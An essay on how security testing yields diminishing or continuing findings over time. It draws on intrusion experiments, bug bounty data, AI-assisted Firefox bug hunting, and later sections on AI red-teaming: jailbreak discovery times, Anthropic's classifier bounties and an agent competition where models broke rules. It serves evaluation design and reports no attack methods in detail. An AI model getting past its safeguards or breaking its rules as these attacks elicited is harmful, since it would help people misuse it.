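In *Security intrusion process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) tried to observe how an attack develops over time, which the surveys leave out. They invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. From this and similar experiments, they hypothesized that an attack has three phases. In their account, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck in the learning phase, much more frequent in the standard phase, and rarer again in the innovative phase.

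A test that ends during the learning phase will probably find little, even on a weak system. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports that the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution during the standard phase. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have gone without one. If breaches come every four hours on average, for example, there is a 14% chance of none in a given eight hours. A test that stops in this phase leaves an incomplete list of possible breaches, and the testers will have seen no slowdown to warn them of it. Breaches slow down in the innovative phase, and a manager who ends the test then for that reason will have learned mainly how well the system resists the attacks that came easily to the testers.

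This differs in shape from the discovery curve with constant detection rates, which is steepest on the first day. It's only a hypothesis, based on students in the 1990s. A professional who knows the type of target would presumably get through the learning phase faster. AI evaluators may have to repeat part of that phase with each new model, because they must work out which prompts and harness suit it.

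The researchers' earlier pilot shows how hard this is to measure. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes how they let students attack 22 university workstations and a shared file server for seven weeks. Thirteen students sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which the students mostly seem to have known beforehand. The most popular method was to restart a workstation in a mode that gave the user full control of it. All nine students who tried this succeeded, and seven went on to take over the whole system.

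The drop in reports after the early burst does not necessarily mean the system had run out of flaws, because the students were also doing less work as the weeks went by. Some gave up after taking over the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. For this reason, Olovsson and colleagues argued that security researchers should measure breaches against the attacker's effort, including skill and equipment as well as hours. They did not manage to combine these into one number. Some students left out the time they spent planning, and it was unclear how to compare an hour's reading with a password-guessing program that ran on 22 machines for a day.

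They had also begun without an end date because they thought a deadline might make attackers change their plans, but activity fell so low that they eventually announced one. When the deadline arrived, one student was still waiting for another user to run a booby-trapped program, a delay that more staff would not have shortened.

The exponential pattern may not hold across many different systems. In a 2014 study of more than 260,000 computers, Hannes Holm found that a Pareto distribution fitted the time to first intrusion better than an exponential one. Under a Pareto distribution, the longer a computer has gone without an intrusion, the less likely it is to have one the next day. For example, if the average time to first intrusion is 100 days, under an exponential distribution 0.7% of computers would have had no intrusion after 500 days and 0.005% after 1,000. Under one Pareto distribution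 with the same average, the shares would be 2.8% and 0.8%.

Unequal rates would produce this pattern, for the same reason they give a discovery curve a long tail. Attackers get into the weak computers early, and those that remain are mostly strong or of little interest. Holm's result therefore doesn't contradict the Swedish experiment, in which similar students attacked a single system. It is also less comparable to an assessment, because Holm counted detected intrusions, not the results of contracted tests. The data omit unnoticed intrusions, and a computer may have lasted a long time only because nobody tried hard to break into it.

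### Twelve weeks for European financial firms

European regulators decided that large financial firms need much longer tests than most of Rapid7's customers bought. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), systemically important banks, large payment companies, major trading venues and some insurers must undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards, which follow TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests.

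The active phase, in which the testers attack, must last at least 12 weeks. It typically follows about four weeks of gathering intelligence on likely attackers. The Commission says it set this minimum to give testers enough time to carry out every stage of a realistic attack and reach their "flags", the agreed objectives inside the firm's critical systems. It cites experience with TIBER-EU but gives no figures on what shorter tests missed.

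The extra weeks in a threat-led test go to a different kind of work. According to the European Commission, an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation. A threat-led test covers the firm's people and procedures as well as its technology, and follows at least three attack scenarios on live systems. The firm's security staff don't know about the test, so the testers have to avoid detection as a real intruder would. Because the work differs, comparing a twelve-week threat-led test with a one-week ordinary test can't show how much an eleventh or twelfth week adds.

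The rules also let the firm make up for limited time by giving testers more access. If the testers get stuck, including for lack of time, the few insiders who manage the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a connection to the internal network. The testers can then examine the later stages of an attack without completing the earlier ones. Similarly, Pulse Security says that testers who can read the source code build a more complete picture of the system in the same number of hours.

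Even in these tests, testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack out-of-scope systems without permission. The longer minimum duration therefore does little to close the gap in denial-of-service testing.

### Longer tests usually have different targets

Comparing the findings of long and short penetration tests doesn't isolate the effect of extra time, because clients don't choose the length at random. Rapid7 explained in 2020 that the hours depend on the size and complexity of the network and on "how deep the client wants to go". Pulse Security's staff study the target before they quote a price. Long tests therefore tend to have large targets, which probably have more flaws to begin with.

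Comparing clients can hide the diminishing returns of longer testing. Suppose one client has a small network with 10 flaws and buys 40 hours of testing, which finds 8 of them. Another has a large network with 40 flaws and buys 120 hours, which finds 28. The testers on the large network might have found 13 flaws in their first 40 hours, 9 in the next 40 and 6 in the last 40. But comparing the two clients would suggest that returns increase with time, because three times the hours produced three and a half times the findings.

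The opposite error is also possible. A cautious bank that has already fixed its obvious flaws might order a long test and get a short list of findings, which would make long tests look unproductive. Results can also affect how long a test lasts. In one Rapid7 test, a consultant phoned a law firm's staff and persuaded them to run malicious software. When the consultant reported cracking the password to an account that controlled the network, the client ordered the calls to stop immediately because the point was proven. Cases like this make short tests look more productive than they are.

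Rapid7's surveys are good evidence of what its clients bought, and reasonable evidence that the starting point affects the results. Clients who chose internal tests may have differed from the rest, but it's hard to believe that this explains a gap as large as 86% against 53% for captured credentials. The surveys don't show how much a second week adds. Rapid7 would have to publish the date of each finding within each test so that readers could compare the first and second weeks on the same target.

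In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), all participants had the same target. The human testers together found 49 distinct, validated vulnerabilities, and each found between 3 and 13. Every tester found at least one critical flaw that gave system- or administrator-level access. Any one of them could therefore have shown a client that an intruder could do serious damage, but none would have given the client more than 27% of the 49 vulnerabilities.

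Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. By the logic of the Good–Turing estimate, this suggests many more remained undiscovered, though perhaps fewer than it seems, since people may have explored different parts of a large target. The testers also kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, so they probably stopped because of the deadline, not because they had run out of flaws to find.

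Testers who worked longer did not do better, at least by the experiment's measure of active time, which was based on typing and so missed reading, thinking and waiting for a scan to finish. The result also comes from comparing different people, so it reflects differences between testers more than what any one of them would have found with another day.

Several AI agents attacked the same target, and most of them stopped early. Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. More time would have added nothing to their results unless someone had restarted them.

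## What bug bounties show about long searches by many people

A penetration test ends when the contract does, but a bug bounty can stay open for years and draw in hundreds of people. Bounty records therefore show what happens to findings long after a one-week test would have stopped. The records cover reports and payments, but almost never how long people searched or how many searched and found nothing. As in the Swedish students' experiment, a drop in reports may mean only that people are searching less.

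### Reports come in a burst and then tail off slowly

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses dated records of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. The records run from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. They exclude private programmes and another 45 public ones that didn't disclose details of their rewards.

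In most programmes, the number of rewarded reports per week peaked within weeks of launch. It then fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the programme's age in weeks. By that curve, week 10 brings 40% as many reports as week 1, and week 100 brings 16%. The running total grows roughly as t^0.6, so doubling a programme's age raises its total by about half.

The curve fits the data only loosely. Maillart and colleagues also write that the initial peak accounts for most discoveries, but the curve puts less than a quarter of the first hundred weeks' reports in the first ten. Presumably the opening burst was sharper than the curve, or many programmes were still young. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern at all. Twitter's reports arrived at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

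The exponent is a poor forecast for an AI assessment even if the general shape carries over. Programmers keep changing the software covered by a bounty, which adds new flaws to find in later weeks. A checkpoint stays the same while people test it, so findings might decline sooner. But paid assessors, unlike bounty hunters, can't leave whenever they like, so an assessment might keep producing findings for longer.

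### New people add more than extra finds from the same people

Maillart and colleagues modelled a single researcher's progress in one programme. They set the chance of a first find at 1, and each later find is β times as likely as the one before, where β is a constant below 1. If β is 0.8, for example, the chance of reaching a second find is 80%, a third 64%, and an eleventh about 11%. The researcher's expected total is 1/(1 − β), or five finds in this example, even if the programme has no time limit.

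The company can try to keep the researcher interested by paying more for later finds. With a β of 0.8, each reward would have to be 25% larger than the last to keep the expected payment constant. In the HackerOne data, rewards rose, but not fast enough. The chance of a researcher making a k-th find in one programme fell as k^(−1.85), while cumulative rewards grew as k^1.40. Going from the tenth find to the twentieth therefore cut the chance by 72% and the expected payoff by 27%. Researchers could expect to earn more by moving between programmes. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all programmes, the chance fell only as k^(−1.05), and the same doubling raised the expected payoff by 14%.

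The observed chance falls more slowly at high counts than it would with a single β. One likely reason is that β differs between people. Anyone still reporting after ten finds is probably unusually able or persistent, much as the flaws that remain late in a search are unusually hard to find.

The total number of finds across a whole programme, by contrast, grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers taking part, so twice as many researchers went with 2.14 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in which each tester has slightly different skills and habits, tries different inputs, and so exposes flaws that others would miss. People can't easily change their skills, so once they have found the flaws that suit those skills, further finds get much harder. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend money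 on recruiting newcomers rather than on retaining researchers who have already done well.

The result probably overstates what an extra person adds. Programmes with many flaws or generous rewards attract more researchers, which explains part of the relationship. The data also consist of rewards, so the headcount probably leaves out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted has at least one find, some of the growth in finds with headcount results from how people were counted. The study counts successive finds, not hours, so it can't show how much a researcher finds on the tenth day compared with the first.

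For an AI assessment, this is moderate evidence for bringing in a second team with a different background before giving the same team another two weeks. The case is weaker when the assessment period is very short, because a new team has to spend part of it learning the system.

### Two people seldom report the same flaw

If different people find different flaws, duplicate reports should be rare. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, checked this using 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium (the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome) from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for the Firefox browser from 2012 to 2022. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person reported it again.

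| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Mean days from first report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| External reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |

Ordinary users have the stable versions, and the development versions are mostly for testers. In both browsers, more than 90% of the known flaws in the stable version were found by only one person, although hundreds of people were looking.

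These rates understate how often people would rediscover flaws if nobody fixed them. Nobody can find a flaw again once programmers fix it, and they fix a fifth of all flaws within five days of the first report, when a second report is most likely. Among flaws still unfixed after ten days, the daily chance of rediscovery was about a fifth to a quarter of its first-day level. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

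As a crude estimate, dividing the rediscovery rates for the stable versions by the average time to a fix gives a roughly 0.1% chance per day that someone else finds the same flaw. If that chance stayed constant, it would take a year and a half or more for half of such flaws to be found again. The real time could be shorter, since people who see that a flaw has already been reported may not report it again. But known flaws are on average easier to find than unknown ones, so a typical undiscovered flaw would probably take longer to find.

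Low overlap therefore suggests that many flaws remain. But putting these figures straight into a capture–recapture formula would overestimate the number, because the finders search different places. In Chromium, 79% of external reports concerned stable versions, compared with 50% of internal ones. Google's staff most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. In Firefox, internal reports clustered in one part of the JavaScript engine and external ones in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

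Attackers differ from both groups. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports. These numbers are small, but they suggest that even thousands of friendly testers may not find the same kinds of flaws as attackers.

Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in development versions are easier to find than those in stable versions, and that early testing removes many of them before release. Chromium's development versions had about a sixth as many external reporters as its stable versions, and programmers fixed their flaws much faster. Yet people rediscovered development flaws about three times as often per day of exposure. In Firefox the daily rates were about equal, so the only evidence there that development flaws are easier to find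 is that fewer people were looking for them.

### Hunters follow the money

Bug hunters leave existing bounty programmes for newer ones. In the HackerOne data, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme, after allowing for the existing programme's age, popularity and average reward. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. A falling report count therefore partly reflects departures, and a company that reads it as a sign of safety will be too optimistic.

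Whether hunters stick to easy flaws seems to depend on the pay. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied a change that Google made in July 2024 to its main bounty programme, whose rewards had barely changed since 2013. Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and kept rewards for the lowest tier the same. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using two Google programmes with unchanged reward tables as controls. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers and excluded flaws from special events and grants.

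After the change, the programme received about 13 more flaws a month than the roughly 37 it had received before (the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 4 to 22). Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment would bring about 20% more flaws. But the overall increase disappeared when they excluded all cloud flaws. Google had launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, with its own publicity, in October 2024.

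The effect was much larger for the top categories, and it remained when the cloud flaws were excluded. Tier 0 finds rose from 6 in 18 months (one every three months) to 20 in six months (more than three a month). Reports that Google's reviewers rated exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. The comparison programmes showed no significant change.

Most of the 20 Tier 0 flaws had probably been there for a while, and few people had thought them worth the effort of looking for. Google's programmers are unlikely to have suddenly started adding ten times as many. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how many flaws existed at any time, so this is an inference, but it seems a safe one. A company looking at the six finds from the earlier period could easily have concluded that its most sensitive products were nearly free of such flaws.

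They also suggest that hunters were already finding nearly all the easy flaws they could, which would explain why the overall count responded so weakly. That may be true, but there are more mundane explanations. Rewards for lesser flaws rose less or not at all, and people who find a flaw by chance during their ordinary work may report it whatever the payment.

The extra finds came from both old and new participants. Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws overall afterwards but more in Tier 0, so they apparently redirected their effort. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. The data don't show whether this group was more skilled or just worked harder.

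Bug bounty hunters can find difficult flaws, but their attention drifts away from difficult targets and old programmes, so bounty records are a bad guide to how many flaws remain. An AI developer who pays outside testers a flat fee per finding would probably get the same distortion, with many minor jailbreaks and few attempts at anything that takes a month.

### One company's record before and after a bounty

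The studies so far compare different programmes or different rewards. FINN.no, a Norwegian online marketplace, provides rare data on a bounty that followed penetration tests of the same target. The data come from the slides for a conference talk, *The Bug Bounty Effect* (Vaagland, 2025). Vaagland set up the bounty, is now head of product security at FINN.no's parent company, and recommends bounties to every large company. The figures therefore come from an advocate, and nobody has audited them.

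FINN.no had bought penetration tests for more than 15 years, including monthly visits by an outside firm and, at one stage, two larger tests a year. Around 2019 it was recording about 15 findings a year. The average flaw had been live for more than 800 days, and the oldest for 11 years. The company started its bug bounty in September 2019. By 2025 it had fixed more than 700 flaws reported through the bounty, well over 100 a year.

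The variety of findings may be more informative than the number. Four years of penetration tests had found 8 types of weakness. The bounty found 22 in its first year and 45 over five years, so it was still finding new types after the first year. Some of the later types may have arrived with new code, since the company was releasing more than 1,000 changes a week.

In one case, a rule meant to block access to internal pages had a gap for three years. No penetration test or automated scanner found it, but a bounty hunter reported it seven days after the programme began. Hunters reported three more ways past the same rule over the following year, evidently because each fix had blocked only the method reported.

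Vaagland also describes a critical finding from 2025 that was outside the programme's scope. A password-like token with sweeping access to the company's software had been exposed for six years in a file the company published in 2019. The bounty platform would have rejected the report under the written rules, but Vaagland's team accepted it.

The bounty format alone does not explain these results. The programme also brought in more people and far more total hours, ran continuously, and began with a backlog of old flaws, and the company's security team grew from one person to five. Still, the record shows that findings from years of competent but similar tests can level off at about 15 a year while hundreds of flaws remain. Vaagland reports that findings per year are now falling and that other methods still turn up different types of flaw, so the company still buys penetration tests.

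### AI systems reopened searches that looked nearly finished

Firefox was about as well searched as software gets, with a long-running bounty, an internal security team and years of fuzzing. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, and an observer could have mistaken that low, steady rate for the natural one.

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model flagged its first real flaw after twenty minutes. While staff were checking and filing that one, it produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity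 flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Many of the remaining reports were ordinary bugs, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs Claude found.

Mozilla then built its own harness, which let the models write and run tests to check whether suspected bugs were real. Earlier models without such a harness had raised too many false alarms to be useful. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the newer Mythos Preview model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in one release in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It made 423 fixes that month, with more than 100 people contributing code. The search and repairs took about two months, from the first AI-assisted work in February to the April release.

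Mozilla bases its severity ratings on the kind of crash a bug causes and does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit it. One high-severity bug is normally not enough to take over the browser, because an attacker would have to get through several layers of defence.

The AI systems worked on a large scale, but so had the fuzzers, for years, so more effort alone doesn't explain the jump. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, and some were in code that both Mozilla and outsiders had fuzzed heavily. The fuzzers' detection rate for those bugs was probably close to zero, and running them on more machines would have achieved little. It is harder to say how much of the jump came from the better model and how much from the better harness, since Mozilla improved both at once.

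Mozilla wrote after the April search that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised security model. The model had found another 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code written since April, or in parts of the browser that Mozilla had not yet scanned because it was concentrating on selected files. But a different searcher could still find dozens of serious flaws six months after the largest clean-up in Firefox's history.

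A smaller project, radare2, gives a more direct comparison between two AI searchers. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer of this free program for analysing other programs describes having fixed everything that an early version of OpenAI's security tool found at the start of the year. In October the maintainer signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived, each with a way to reproduce the problem, and the maintainer spotted no false alarms among them. This is one person's account, and the second system benefited from several months' progress in AI and a detailed prompt that the maintainer had prepared with another model.

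These cases suggest that saturation depends on both the searcher and the target. A team of AI red-teamers that has stopped finding anything new can fairly report that it has exhausted its own methods, but it can't infer that a different team, or next year's model, would also find nothing new. The same applies to bounties on AI safeguards, which rely on whoever is interested at the time.

Long searches may still eventually run out of flaws to find. SecurityWeek reported that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote on Mozilla's blog that he does not expect future models to uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability. Mozilla also has some direct evidence that earlier flaws are gone. Outside researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's protective sandbox that all relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla changed the browser's design to remove it instead of fixing them one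 at a time. When staff read the harness's logs, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried that route and failed every time. Finding nothing is much stronger evidence that a flaw is absent when logs show determined attempts to exploit it.

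## How quickly AI red teams find failures

Few published red-team results on AI models report both how much work the testers did and what they found. Those that do are mostly about jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks, where one method works across a whole set of forbidden requests, are the most worrying. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a universal jailbreak could help with nearly all of them.

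Most of the figures come from developers testing their own safeguards. AISI is the main exception.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but its experts were taking much longer to break the best-defended ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with the later system took an expert more than 7 hours and required a new method. The two attacks worked about equally well.

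This 40-fold increase is for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, so it is not an industry average. AISI found that the same model often breaks much faster on other topics. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

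AISI's 2026 results cover cyberattacks, so they can't be added to the biological comparison. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

AISI found a partial jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) within a few hours. It worked on single questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. In a statement that Anthropic published with the model, AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window". It also warned that the times don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because the testers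 had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

Each of these times seems to come from a single search, so luck plays a part. Suppose an expert's chance of success is the same every hour, and the average search takes 7 hours. The expert would finish within the first hour 13% of the time and take more than 14 hours 14% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours, but it could easily explain the difference between 6 and 7 hours.

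### A fixed review becomes less informative as safeguards improve

Suppose a review gives one expert a 40-hour week to attack a model's safeguards. If the expert finds a universal jailbreak in 10 minutes, almost the whole week is left to look for others, try other topics and check the developer's fixes. If finding one takes 7 hours, most of the first day is used up. Should the developer then need two days for a fix, the expert would have two days left to test it, and the developer would probably release any second round of fixes unchecked.

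Another 40-fold increase would bring the expert's average time to find a universal jailbreak to 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Assuming again that the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, the expert's chance of finding one within the 40 hours would fall from 99.7% to 13%. The review would usually find none, as it would for a system ten times as strong, so reviewers could no longer tell the two systems apart.

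Measuring effort in money has the same limitation, because it gives only a minimum cost when testers fail to jailbreak a model. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers reliably jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

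Adding experts helps less when each stage of an attack depends on the one before. In AISI's attack on Fable 5, testers had to find the first jailbreak before they could extend it to longer tasks.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen both what users ask a model and what it answers. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which outsiders attacked an early version. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

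Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated against participants' survey responses, and they warn that the surveys may have inflated it. None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

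The programmer Simon Willison objected to this goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap in the protection. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, so the bounty found either nine serious flaws or none, depending on how many answers count as a success. Sharma and colleagues had already argued that the best attacks mostly exploited the automatic grading and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five.

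They also excluded one report that had at first looked like a universal jailbreak. It worked because Anthropic had made a mistake in deploying the classifiers, which had themselves flagged the harmful text correctly. This distinction matters for designing classifiers, but a real attacker would still have obtained the text.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge to jailbreak a model, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours and holding more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

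If Anthropic had planned its challenge for five days instead of a week, it would have accurately reported that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. Assuming effort was spread evenly over the week, those people would have spent about 2,600 hours on attacks, far more than most outside assessors can put into a pre-deployment review. Most readers would have wrongly concluded that the system could withstand such attacks.

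The late successes are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the four people who finished had each been equally likely to do so on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been 0.7%. Participants were probably building on what they had learned earlier in the week, and some may have learned from each other. They may also have worked harder towards the end, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But even if half of all the effort had come in the last two days, the chance would have been only 6%. Successes were becoming more frequent when the challenge ended, so an eighth day might well have brought more.

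The system in the challenge may have been weaker than the one in the bounty. The bounty version was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and the challenge apparently used a later version that refused far less. But the results don't prove that the challenge system was weaker. If testers in the bounty had found universal jailbreaks at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have had a 28% chance of finding none.

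Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have responded to the attacks. A real attacker, however, has more than a week.

### Later classifiers and the people who beat them

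Anthropic then tested four more systems with bounties. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as a serious finding if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The first system, which resembled the 2025 design, had 13 serious findings in 695,000 attempts. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions. The next system judged each answer together with its question, and had 2 serious findings in 226,000 attempts. A two-stage version that used less compute had 5 serious findings in 569,000 attempts. The final version, meant for everyday use, had 1 serious finding in 198,000 attempts.

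Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version was the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of findings per attempt, but that rate is based on one finding, which is very little evidence. At the two-stage version's rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious flaw about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards for the last two tests, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. This may have discouraged people from reporting some partial jailbreaks, much as Google's bounty hunters pursued the flaws that paid more.

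According to a footnote about the two-stage version, nobody in the bounty had found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions after 569,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. As with Firefox and FINN.no, one group could still find serious flaws after a large search by another had stopped finding them.

The reported discovery times can make failures seem quicker to find than they were. The one serious finding in the final version took the successful tester 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. An assessor who hired one typical participant for 30 hours would have had about a 2% chance of getting this finding.

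The times suggest how long a single person needs to keep going. For the oldest system, the people who found the four attacks that got it to answer every question reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. In Anthropic's original bounty, the average active participant spent about 26 hours, so many people probably stopped before the point at which others succeeded. A review that gives each tester two days on a well-defended topic would stop even earlier.

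### A competition in which every model failed

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan and AISI ran a month-long public competition to attack AI agents, models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools to test for failures such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes.

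More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 1 in 29. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario it faced, so a shorter competition would probably have reached the same general conclusion. But it might have ranked the models differently, because the organisers added new scenarios each week and introduced one model, OpenAI's o3, late. The organisers caution that the late start may have inflated o3's failure rate, presumably because participants had already learned which attacks worked.

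The 62,000 successes represent fewer than 62,000 distinct flaws. They covered at most 968 combinations of model and scenario, so each combination failed at least 64 times on average. Many attacks also worked on several models with little change, so the number of underlying weaknesses could be much smaller than 968.

To see how success grows with the number of attempts, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios, and increasing the number to 100 added little.

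This curve is very steep and has almost no tail. If every scenario had a 40% chance of failing on each attempt, ten attempts would break 99% of them, which is close to what happened. By contrast, a minority of the harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues studied almost never succeeded. The organisers, however, were replaying attacks that had already worked on at least one model, so their curve shows how fast someone with a good collection of attacks can break a model. It does not include the month that 2,000 people spent assembling the collection.

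An assessor could save time by trying known attacks first, since they can show within a few attempts that an agent is weak. The rest of the assessment could then be spent searching for new attacks. An agent that withstands the known attacks still needs to be tested against new ones.

### Red-team hours at launch in 2026

Developers now report much larger efforts. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. A public bounty on similar safeguards had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, four days before Anthropic published the model's system card.

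OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and that it planned to keep searching after release. That is about a month of continuous work for 1,000 chips. GPU hours don't convert well into human hours, because a program that repeats variations of the same idea may try fewer kinds of attack than one inventive person.

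The launch total for Fable 5 gives little information about partial jailbreaks. After the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that this led to an export control directive. Anthropic said the method had not exposed any capabilities unique to its strongest models, but it released an improved classifier. So outsiders could find a problem serious enough to need a fix even though nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

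When another researcher published apparent jailbreaks, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. According to SecurityWeek, the company said the others contained only information that was already public. This dispute is harder to settle because Anthropic was judging its own product and only it could check its usage records.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes account of how hard they are to find. On that part of the scale, a jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or very easy to find, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. A zero makes sense while the method is secret. Once someone publishes it, others can use it without repeating that work, and this part of the score rises from zero to the maximum even though the model hasn't changed.

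In the system card, Anthropic writes that it expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". If they do, a review that gives experts two or three days should find no universal jailbreak. Finding none would be consistent with Anthropic's claim, but only a weak test of it.

### How the results compare with security testing

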